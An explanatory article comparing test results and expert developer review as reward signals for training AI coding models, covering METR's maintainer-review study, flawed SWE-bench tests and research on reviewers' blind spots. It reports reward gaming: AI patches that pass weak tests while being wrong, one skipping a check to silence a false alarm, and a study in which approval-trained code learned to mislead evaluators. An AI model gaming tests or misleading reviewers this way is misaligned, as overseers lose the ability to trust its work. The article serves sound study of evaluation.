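# Expert developer judgment and test results as reward signals for AI coding models

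## Two ways to score a program

An AI coding model is a language model that writes and changes computer programs. In reinforcement learning, one of the later stages of its training, the model attempts programming tasks and receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt. The training procedure then makes the kinds of attempts that received higher rewards more likely. For code, the reward usually comes from running the program against tests. Software projects have an older way of deciding whether code is good enough, in which an experienced developer reads it. A model rewarded only for passing tests can receive full reward for code that a developer would reject, or no reward for code that a developer would accept.

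### From attempt to update

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, build a training task from a software project's files (the repository) in their initial state, the text of a bug report or feature request (the issue), and a program that checks the result (the verifier). The model reads the issue, searches and edits the files, runs commands and submits a patch, which is a list of lines to add and remove. *FC-SWE* (2026), which concerns the same kind of training, defines an attempt as everything from the repository's original state to the verifier's evaluation of the patch. The model makes several attempts at each task, which differ because it picks its words partly at random.

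The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. A training algorithm then turns the rewards into a change to the model. One widely used algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Older methods train a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and uses the average of the group as the yardstick. The advantage *A* of attempt *i* is

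*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ the mean reward of all attempts at that task and σ their standard deviation. If the advantage is positive, the update makes the text of that attempt more probable; if it is negative, less probable. Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25, so the passing attempts lie 0.75 above it and the failing ones 0.25 below. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58. Every word of an attempt receives the same advantage, so a clumsy line in a passing patch gets exactly as much credit as the line that fixed the bug.

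The division by σ is optional. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed dropping it because σ is small when nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail, so dividing by it gives those tasks extra weight. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the example of a group that splits seven to one, where σ is 0.33 and the division triples every advantage. In an evenly split group, the division only doubles them. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without the division, hard tasks with only a few correct answers count for less, and those may be the ones a model could learn most from.

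With or without the division, the advantages are all zero in a group where every attempt passes or every attempt fails. Wu and colleagues object that this ignores differences among failed attempts, some of which come much closer than others. It also ignores differences among successful ones. If all eight patches in a group pass, the model learns nothing from the fact that one is tidy and seven are messy. If some attempts fail, the tidy and messy patches that pass are all reinforced equally. Training on tests therefore doesn't encourage any quality that is unrelated to passing.

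### The test reward

A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. The standard method for scoring work on real projects comes from *SWE-bench*, a benchmark by Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023). They gathered about 90,000 pull requests (changes proposed to a project for review) from 12 popular Python repositories and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue and that also changed the project's tests. Then they ran the changed tests twice, once on the old code and once with the human developer's fix. A fail-to-pass test fails the first time and passes the second, and it checks whether the issue is gone. A pass-to-pass test passes both times, and it checks that the patch has not broken what worked before. This left 2,294 tasks, each with at least one fail-to-pass test, and the median task also has 51 pass-to-pass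 tests. A patch resolves the task only if all of the tests pass.

The test reward, which many papers call a verifiable correctness reward, trains a model on whether its program passes all the tests. Some systems instead reward the share of tests passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the two on programming problems and found that partial credit speeds up early training but does not improve final performance. Models trained either way ended up solving nearly the same tasks.

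Tests became the standard reward over a few years. In the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), early work on describing code in words, from 2018 on, rewarded overlap with a reference text because there was nothing to run. CodeRL trained a program-writing model on unit test results in 2022. PPO-Coder followed in 2023 and added a bonus for structural similarity to a reference solution, because so many attempts earned no reward. From 2024, systems such as SWE-Gym and DeepSWE applied the test reward to whole repositories. SWE-RL (2025) was an exception, rewarding similarity to the human patch and running no tests. Tests need no human annotators, and their results do not depend on another model whose standards may drift. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* by Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) calls execution correctness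 the dominant reward in recent practice but criticizes it as coarse, because code that does not parse and code that runs but fails every test both score zero.

### Practitioner judgment

Practitioner judgment is an experienced developer's verdict on code. It comes in several forms, which carry different information. A maintainer, a developer who decides which changes enter a project, either merges or declines a pull request. This yes-or-no decision also reflects whether the project wants the change at all. A preference between two versions is easier to give, but it doesn't show whether either version is good. In a comment, a developer names a particular fault and often a remedy, but someone has to interpret the comment to turn it into a number. Developers who work with a coding model also keep some of its code and delete the rest. This verdict takes no extra effort to collect but is the hardest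 to interpret, since people also delete good code when their plans change.

Most of what is known about the content of such verdicts comes from research on code review. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) describe a process in which the author submits code and the reviewer either accepts it or returns it with comments, for as many rounds as needed. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 defects from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters of the defects made the code harder to understand or change but had no effect on what the software visibly did, so tests that run the program cannot find them. Beller and colleagues sorted more than 1,400 changes made during review in two open-source projects and also found a ratio of 75 to 25. Code comments accounted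 for 20% of the changes and names in the code for 10%. The sample is narrow, because only these two of more than 30 projects that claimed to review every change actually did, but the ratio was the same across companies, students and volunteers.

Code review also serves purposes that have little to do with the code being reviewed. In a study of teams at Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird found that developers said their main motive was finding defects, but the reviews were less about defects than expected and did much to spread knowledge within the team. A merge decision from such a review is therefore a somewhat impure measure of code quality.

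It is also expensive. One pass through the roughly 144,000 questions in *DeepSeekMath*, at the 64 answers per question that the method sampled, would require over nine million verdicts. No team of developers will supply that, so something else has to stand in for them:

- A static analyzer inspects code without running it and reports defects, complexity or breaches of style.
- A reward model learns from people's preferences between answers and then scores new ones.
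- A language-model judge reads the code and grades it on instruction.

Masud and colleagues group human and model judgments together as "preference". It is better to separate them when asking what developers value, because a substitute for developers is only as good as its agreement with them. *Concerns identified in code review* (Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe, 2022) gives a rough measure of that agreement for analyzers. It examined reviewers' objections in seven open-source projects, and according to the blog post *What are code reviews really good for?*, a tool could have accurately detected 38% of the defects. Substitutes can also disagree with each other. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), models revised their code using an analyzer's feedback. The analyzer then found fewer issues, but a language-model judge rated the revised code lower for every model, so at least one of the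 two must have differed from what a developer would have thought.

### What there is to judge

The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 defines terms for describing software quality. Its 2023 edition, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Systems and Software Engineering* (2024), lists nine main characteristics. Kadam's review of 628 studies on techniques for improving generated code applies four of them to source code, and those four are enough here.

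Correctness is a program's ability to produce accurate results. Tests detect inaccurate results directly, but only for the inputs someone thought to try. Someone reading the code can reason about the other inputs, though less reliably.

Efficiency is how much time, memory and other resources a program uses. An ordinary test reveals slowness only when the program hits a time limit. A reader may spot a wasteful loop, but measuring efficiency usually works better than judging it by reading the code. In one benchmark that Kadam cites, GPT-4's solutions took on average 3.12 times as long to run as the human reference solutions.

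Security is a program's ability to protect data and withstand attack. Ordinary tests check that a program works when used as intended, so they can miss attacks, which use it in other ways. In BaxBench, another benchmark in Kadam's survey, researchers ran real exploits against server programs that had passed their functional tests, and the exploits succeeded against about half. Finding the vulnerabilities by reading the code takes the right training, and even trained readers find only some of them. In a user study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe it was secure.

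The standard defines maintainability as how effectively and efficiently a product's intended maintainers can change it. It divides maintainability into modularity (a change to one part does not affect the others), reusability, analysability (a reader can find the cause of a fault or foresee the effect of a change), modifiability and testability. Maintainability is the only one of the standard's nine characteristics that is not listed as having a significant influence on the product's primary users. Poor maintainability instead affects the people who work on the code later. Tests mostly check what a user would notice, so they miss maintainability almost entirely, and people usually judge it by reading the code.

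A small example makes the point. A shop charges 5 for delivery, nothing on orders of 50 or more, and always 10 extra for express. Here are two functions that compute the fee:

```python
def shipping_fee(total, express):
    fee = 0 if total >= 50 else 5
    if express:
        fee += 10
    return fee
```

```python
def shipping_fee(total, express):
    return [5, 0, 15, 10][(total >= 50) + 2 * bool(express)]
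```

Both pass these tests:

```python
assert shipping_fee(20, False) == 5
assert shipping_fee(50, False) == 0
assert shipping_fee(20, True) == 15
assert shipping_fee(80, True) == 10
```

More tests would not distinguish the two functions, because they return the same fee for every order. But suppose the express surcharge rises to 12. A developer would have to change one obvious number in the first function, but two of the four numbers in the second, where nothing in the code shows which two or why. A crude analyzer could even wrongly rank the second function as less complex, because it is shorter and has no branches to count.

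Differences like this slow down work on larger programs. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite two experiments that compared pairs of systems with the same functions but different structure. In one, adding a feature to the worse-structured system took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer. In the other, implementing changed requirements took 36% longer and fixing errors took 28% longer.

### When the verdicts differ

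Put the two signals side by side and there are four possible outcomes for a patch.

| | Developer approves | Developer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests pass** | Agreement that the patch is good, unless both missed the same fault | A quality outside the tests, a weak test, or the reviewer's mistake or taste |
| **Tests fail** | An over-strict test, or a bug the reviewer overlooked | Agreement that the patch is bad, unless both are wrong |

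Patches that pass the tests but that developers reject matter most for training, because a test-based reward gives them full credit. METR, which evaluates AI models, has studied this case by asking maintainers to review patches that passed. A maintainer may reject a patch for a quality that no test of the output could detect, as with the second shipping function. Or the tests may be weak, and the patch wrong on some input that nobody tried. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench is open to this second problem because it runs only the test files that the original fix changed. The paper gives the example of a bug in the algebra library SymPy, where a check for imaginary coordinates raised a false alarm whenever automatic evaluation was off. One AI-written patch stopped the false alarm by skipping the check in that mode, which also lets through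 imaginary coordinates.

If a reviewer objects to a program that passed its tests and can name an input on which the program misbehaves, the tests were weak, and adding a test for that input fixes the gap. If no such input exists, the objection concerns something else, and more tests of the same kind will never capture it.

The reviewer may also be wrong. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an earlier study of 130 code inspections in which 22% of the findings were false positives. In the projects that Beller and colleagues examined, developers discarded between 7% and 35% of review comments, though a discarded comment is not always a mistaken one. Beller and colleagues also expected the number of changes to a patch to depend on who reviewed it, but found no such effect. This is mild evidence against review being mostly personal whim, but two reviewers could ask for the same number of changes without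 asking for the same ones. A reward based on a single reviewer's verdict lacks the obvious check of a second, independent reviewer.

When the tests fail and the developer approves, the first explanation to consider is that a test is too strict and demands some detail the issue never mentioned. Jimenez and colleagues addressed the most obvious form of this problem by removing tasks whose tests call a function that first appears in the human fix, since a model would have to guess its name. Other faults remained, and *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that OpenAI later had professional developers vet a subset of 500 tasks, with three annotators for each, to remove vague issues and misleading tests. In training, an over-strict test pushes the model away from sound solutions towards whatever the test's author happened to write. But the test may just as well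 be right. Reviewers do not check every case, and a pass-to-pass test that fails after a patch has often caught a side effect in a file the reviewer never opened.

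## Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

Project maintainers can show what a test reward misses by reviewing patches that passed the tests. METR published a study in March 2026 that did this with tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the 500 SWE-bench tasks that professional developers had vetted for OpenAI. METR concluded that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

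### Blind review in three projects

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email: two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation generator Sphinx, and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, mixed with 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The AI-written patches came from runs that the research group Epoch AI had already done with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

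The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of each project as it stood at the time of the issue. They knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They either accepted a patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated from 0 to 100% how much progress the patch made towards one they could merge. Two of METR's decisions favored the models. It asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write proper ones, and it removed leftover debugging files from the patches.

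In its main analysis, METR counted a patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected. It could then compare, for each model, the share of tasks where the patch passed the tests with the share where a maintainer would also have merged it.

The maintainers accepted about 68% of the human patches, so METR divided every approval rate by 68%. A score of 100% therefore means that maintainers approve a model's patches as often as the original developers' patches. If they approve a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the model scores 34 / 68 = 50%. METR did not adjust the test scores, because all of the human patches pass the tests.

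On this scale, approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and won approval on about 23%, or 33% with the adjustment. At the unadjusted rate, maintainers accepted roughly two in five of the patches that had passed.

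### Why a third of the merged patches failed

When a maintainer rejects a patch that the project once merged, either standards have changed or two people disagree. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% of the way. Many of the rejections were therefore requests for one more change, but in a yes-or-no verdict they count the same as rejections of bad patches.

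METR repeated its comparison with this softer standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it 80% or higher. The unadjusted gap between test results and maintainers' judgments shrank from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so strictness about finishing touches explains some of the gap, but most of it remains.

Reviewers also disagree about larger matters. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021) describes a patch to the Qt toolkit that one reviewer approved (+2) and another blocked (−2) as too narrow in scope. The reviewers argued for five days without agreeing, and a month later the author abandoned the patch. METR's study can't show how often this happens, because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. Its 68% figure measures something slightly different, how often today's maintainer agrees with the project's past decision.

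The division by 68% also rests on an assumption. Suppose a share *g* of the passing patches is as good as the merged human ones and wins approval 68% of the time, while the rest win approval by mistake with probability *f*. Then

approval rate = 0.68 *g* + *f* (1 − *g*)

METR's method amounts to setting *f*, the rate at which reviewers approve bad patches, to zero. With an approval rate of 39%, this gives *g* = 57%. If reviewers approve one bad patch in ten, *g* falls to 50%. Reviewers do make this mistake, and experiments on misled reviewers suggest that training a model for approval can make it more common. The adjustment may therefore make the models look better than they are.

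METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 29 points.

A reward based on a single maintainer's verdict would give no reward to about a third of the patches that a project had previously merged. Given enough patches, training can average out random disagreement, but the model would still learn any taste that one reviewer applies consistently. METR's figures suggest that a graded estimate of progress would do less harm than a yes or no, since it distinguishes a patch that needs a new variable name from one that needs rewriting.

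### What the maintainers objected to

METR gave maintainers three main reasons to choose from when they rejected a patch. "Core functionality" means the patch does not properly fix the issue or contains bugs. "Breaks other code" means it damages something else in the project. "Code quality" covers verbose code, bad style and disregard for the project's conventions. The first two concern what the program does, so in principle a better test could have caught the fault.

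According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, METR attributed "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors, so style does not account for the whole gap.

Two other studies give a rough idea of how many passing patches contain bugs. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* ran each project's complete set of tests, not just the benchmark's selection, on patches from three AI tools. Of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 7.8% failed the complete set. The researchers then generated tests to distinguish each patch from the human fix, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently. Different behavior isn't necessarily wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6% certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong.

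In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a higher figure, about 20%. They had a language model write plausible but faulty patches, then write tests to catch them. These tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. One task was to make the web framework Django pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must contain text. The human fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI patches left out the conversion and still passed, because the original test only used a password that was already text.

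Further tests can show that roughly 11% to 20% of passing patches are wrong, while METR's maintainers rejected about 61%, or 43% after the adjustment. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and METR's covered only three projects. Still, it suggests that bugs that further tests can expose account for a substantial minority of the rejections. The rest concern quality, or bugs that nobody has written a test for yet.

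The models ranked in a different order by the maintainers' verdicts than by the test results. METR expressed both the verdicts and the test results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
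| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The horizons are rough estimates because most SWE-bench tasks take a similar amount of time and METR had to extrapolate. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches are more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what they were supposed to. With Claude Opus 4, many tasks went from failing the tests to being rejected only for code quality, so the test score rose while approval barely changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed almost as many tests as Sonnet 4.5, but maintainers judged its code considerably worse.

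In LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026), Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul dismisses many of the quality objections as the maintainers' personal opinion. But the maintainers objected much more to GPT-5's patches than to those of models with similar test scores, even though they didn't know which model had written each patch. Mere whims should have been spread evenly across these models, so the maintainers' taste is at least consistent, though other developers may not share it.

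### One attempt, old issues and five models

The models had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and it thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) studied 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, a coding tool, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, accepting 54.9% of the merged ones without changes and the rest after revision. About 46% of all the pull requests were therefore merged as submitted, which is close to the two in five in METR's study. The similarity may be partly coincidence, since developers choose which AI-written changes to submit, while METR submitted everything that passed the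 tests.

The reviews were also somewhat artificial. Projects normally run tests and style checks on every pull request, but METR could not keep these running on old versions of the code. Instead, it told the maintainers that the patches had passed a test-based grader and had them judge the patches by reading the code. Without the usual tools, a reviewer may miss a bug that appears only when the code runs, or reject a patch over formatting that a checker would have flagged beforehand. The maintainers may also have recognized an old human patch, or guessed from its style that a patch came from an AI. They reviewed multiple patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them harsher or more lenient.

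After the adjustment, the gap was 18.3 points in scikit-learn, 23.3 in Sphinx and 43.1 in pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had only one reviewer, so it is unclear whether pytest's larger gap reflects stricter project standards or a stricter reviewer.

METR's finding about progress over time is the weakest part of the study. Approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. If GPT-5 is left out because it was not the best model on the benchmark when it appeared, the difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, approval rose faster than test scores. *Are LLMs not getting better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that a flat line predicts the five approval rates better than a rising one, so language models had not improved at programming for more than a year. Five data points can't support that conclusion either,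 and, as one commenter objected, they mix mid-sized models with flagships.

The five models METR studied are now old. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed the tests on about two thirds of the tasks in METR's sample. Vals AI, which runs benchmarks, lists Claude Opus 5 as passing 98% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take a developer under 15 minutes and 97% of those that take up to an hour. The test score has almost no room left to rise, but METR's data can't show whether maintainers' approval has risen too.

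### An earlier study with harder tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study with even worse results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing library Hypothesis, and passed the human developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's own staff, not the maintainers, reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks. Four of these attempts had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge as it stood.

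All four patches that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other quality problems. One did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers took to do such a task from scratch.

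One task asked for a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emojis and other symbols made of several characters. The model's version passed all 26 of the human developer's test cases, and METR judged its core to be functionally identical to the human one. But the model's version was longer and checked the types of its inputs unnecessarily. It also counted the symbols with new code although the project already had a function for that, so someone would have to maintain both.

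Problems with documentation, formatting and quality were about as common in the patches that passed the tests as in those that failed. Because there were so few patches, this is only weak evidence that passing the tests has little to do with whether a patch has these problems.

The two studies conflict less than their approval rates of zero and about two in five suggest. Tasks in the 2025 study were much larger, with human solutions averaging more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. Missing tests counted against a patch in 2025 but not in 2026, though every 2025 patch had at least three kinds of fault and would have failed even if missing tests were ignored. The 2025 sample was also very small, with only four patches. If each had a 39% chance of approval, all four would still fail about one time in seven.

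### Tests that reject good code

Tests can also reject valid patches. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, and checked this on 31 such patches covering 27 issues. The maintainers found a valid patch for only one issue, or 3.7%. METR did not choose these patches at random, and a sample of 27 issues is compatible with a true rate as high as 18%.

Audits of the tests themselves found far more trouble. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

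- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests demand a particular implementation. One set of tests for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions. A patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before the tests even start.
- In 18.8%, the tests check for features that nobody asked for. A SymPy task describes one bug in a function, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.
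- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI had selected hard tasks, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500, not counting any flawed tasks among the easier ones. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had estimated only 5% to 10%, after inspecting 40 tasks that the top systems failed.

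OpenAI at first recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 suspicious tasks. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate review with five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Some of these tasks accept incomplete work rather than reject good code. The engineers' most common complaint, which applied to 9.4% of the benchmark, was that the tests checked too little.

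METR's one issue in 27 and OpenAI's figures measure different things. OpenAI checked whether a test would reject some correct solution, while METR checked whether a maintainer would have merged the particular patch that failed. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be bad, and even a patch that works has to meet the maintainer's other standards. METR's models were also weaker than today's, and weak models usually fail because their patches are bad.

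As models improve, unfair tests account for more of the remaining failures. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models judge whether each task's tests would reject some reasonable fix. Both models flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-bench Pro tasks. The flagged share was 5% among Verified tasks that at least 90% of the top 30 submissions solved, and 85% among those that none of them solved.

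None of this weakens METR's main result, because an over-strict test can't be the reason a maintainer rejects a patch that passed. But it matters for training, because on a task like the Pylint one, a test reward would reinforce guessing or remembering a name. OpenAI found signs of remembering when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from Django's release notes.

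Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the suspect Verified tests to accept other reasonable fixes. Of 2,186 patches that had failed the original tests, 61% passed the new ones. Some of these patches may be wrong in ways that the new tests no longer check. To see how easily loosening a test lets wrong patches through, the researchers had the model loosen tests that both judges had considered fair, and 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches that the researchers inspected fixed the case described in the issue but missed a related case that the original test had covered.

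## What reviewers miss when approval is the reward

Maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches that had passed their tests, which is a reason to train models on reviewers' verdicts instead of test results. But reviewers also approve some bad code, and a model trained for approval gets full reward for it. A reviewer can miss a defect, be swayed by length or polish, or judge by preferences that other projects don't share. Expertise, time and tools help with only some of these faults.

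### Ten students, ten minutes and two easy tests

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model better at its task or only better at winning approval. In RLHF, people normally rate a model's answers, developers train a reward model to imitate the ratings, and reinforcement learning then trains the original model to score well with the reward model.

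The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of difficult algorithmic exercises with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem. The model was DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which is small by today's standards.

The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they built a substitute. In a pilot study, evaluators had mostly judged a program by writing simple tests for it, 2.4 on average. The substitute therefore gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two evaluators (0.63) and higher than that between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

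Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs the model had written before and after this training. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and did not know which version of the model had written it. They earned $9 for a confident correct verdict and $1 for a confident wrong one.

After the model's training, the students approved 14.3 percentage points more programs, but the share of correct programs barely changed. Their error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to that of a coin toss. On problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the students' approval rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes, even though the group spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests.

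Before the training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of a student's tests. They also contained fewer of the lines students looked for first, such as those that crash on unusual inputs. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled branches, so the students stopped following the logic and relied on their tests. In one case, the program from after the training fooled the evaluator and the earlier one did not, although the later program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%.

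Training a model on approval can make a reviewer miss a larger share of its wrong programs, even if the reviewer gets no worse. Suppose half of a model's wrong programs contain obvious mistakes and half contain subtle ones. A reviewer approves 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 35% overall. If the model then learns to imitate only the approved programs, subtle mistakes will outnumber obvious ones six to one among its wrong programs, and the same reviewer will approve 53% of those programs.

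The model in this experiment learned from a reward based on two easy tests, not from human verdicts, so the result is evidence against weak tests as much as against human approval. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on all of the tests, correctness rose, and the students' approval of wrong programs rose much less.

### A replication that failed

The study also tested question answering on long stories, with similar results. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the code and found serious faults, which they described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post for the blog of ICLR, the conference that had published the study. The code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model was not given the stories, so it could reward an answer only for sounding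 right.

When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll repaired these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas the original study had found no improvement. Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate because real evaluators also work with limited information, but their paper had not mentioned these limits.

The faults in the programming part are milder. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words). That limit favors dense code, which may be why the programs became harder to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this part or repeat any of the human evaluations, so their critique weakens the programming result but doesn't overturn it. In the result's favor, training on all of the tests did raise correctness, presumably under the same limits, so those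 limits alone can't explain why training on two tests didn't.

The critics accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has already happened in products trained on users' reactions. They doubt that the experiment's percentages show how strong the effect is in ordinary training.

### Would maintainers have noticed?

Maintainers know their project and what has gone wrong in it before, and they have no ten-minute limit, which should help. Beller and colleagues cite one paper that describes individual expertise as the key factor in how well a review works, and another that found stark differences in how many defects reviewers catch. Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that their study didn't include more and less capable evaluators.

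The students' task was easier in other ways. They only had to decide whether a short program was correct, they were paid for being right, and they could run the code. METR's maintainers had to judge patches by reading them. Reviewers without a time limit don't necessarily take longer. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people who program with AI, reports that only 25% thoroughly read every line before running the code.

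If maintainers are better than the students at spotting mistakes, the effect should be smaller, but it should disappear only if they spot every kind of mistake equally well. Suppose an expert approves 2% of programs with obvious mistakes and 20% of those with subtle ones. The same training would then raise the expert's approval of wrong programs from 11% to 18%.

### Defects that reviewers miss

Two studies, one by Mäntylä and Lassenius and one by Beller and colleagues, found a three-to-one ratio of maintainability problems to functional ones. That ratio counts only the problems reviewers caught, so it can't show how many they missed. In the code that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied, functional bugs were also scarcer by the time of review because developers had already tested it. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an estimate by Boehm and Basili that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects, which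 means they miss 40%.

The ratio shows that a model would learn mostly about names, documentation and structure from reviewers' comments. Reviewers' expertise also affects what they comment on. The professionals in the study asked for functionality to move to another part of the program, or for new classes, while students more often objected to individual statements and unused variables. The students had plenty of time, on average 88 minutes to prepare for about 188 lines of code, but their programs were much smaller and gave them less design to criticize.

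Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, measured how well developers judge qualities that have a known answer. They showed 18 developers pairs of programs in which one was objectively better. Tests decided which program was correct, a count of processor instructions which was faster, and a static analyzer which was more secure. Three developers judged each pair and the majority decided. The researchers scored an undecided pair as half right. Removing those pairs gives the last column:

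| Quality | Score | Undecided pairs | Correct when decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 18.8% | 93% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 10.6% | 78% |
| Security | 59.7% | 73.9% | 87% |

The low score for security comes almost entirely from pairs in which the developers saw no difference; when they did choose, they were usually right. Used as rewards, those ties would mostly teach a model nothing, since equal rewards produce no update. Efficiency judgments are more dangerous because the developers nearly always chose and were wrong more than one time in five, so a model would learn some bad habits from them. The security figures depend on the analyzer being right, though, and some of the tied pairs may really have been equally secure.

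No developer reported low confidence in any category. This resembles the overconfidence in Perry and colleagues' security study, though participants there were writing code, not reviewing it. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, 2026) directly tested how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines stating what should be true at some point in a program. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. A reviewer's confidence is therefore not much use for deciding which verdicts to trust.

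Giving reviewers more time is unlikely to fix this on its own. Liu and colleagues' developers judged efficiency and security pairs less well than correctness pairs, even though they spent longer on them, an average of 9 minutes per pair compared with 6.8. Security specialists should notice differences that general programmers miss. For efficiency, the obvious remedy is to run both programs and measure them.

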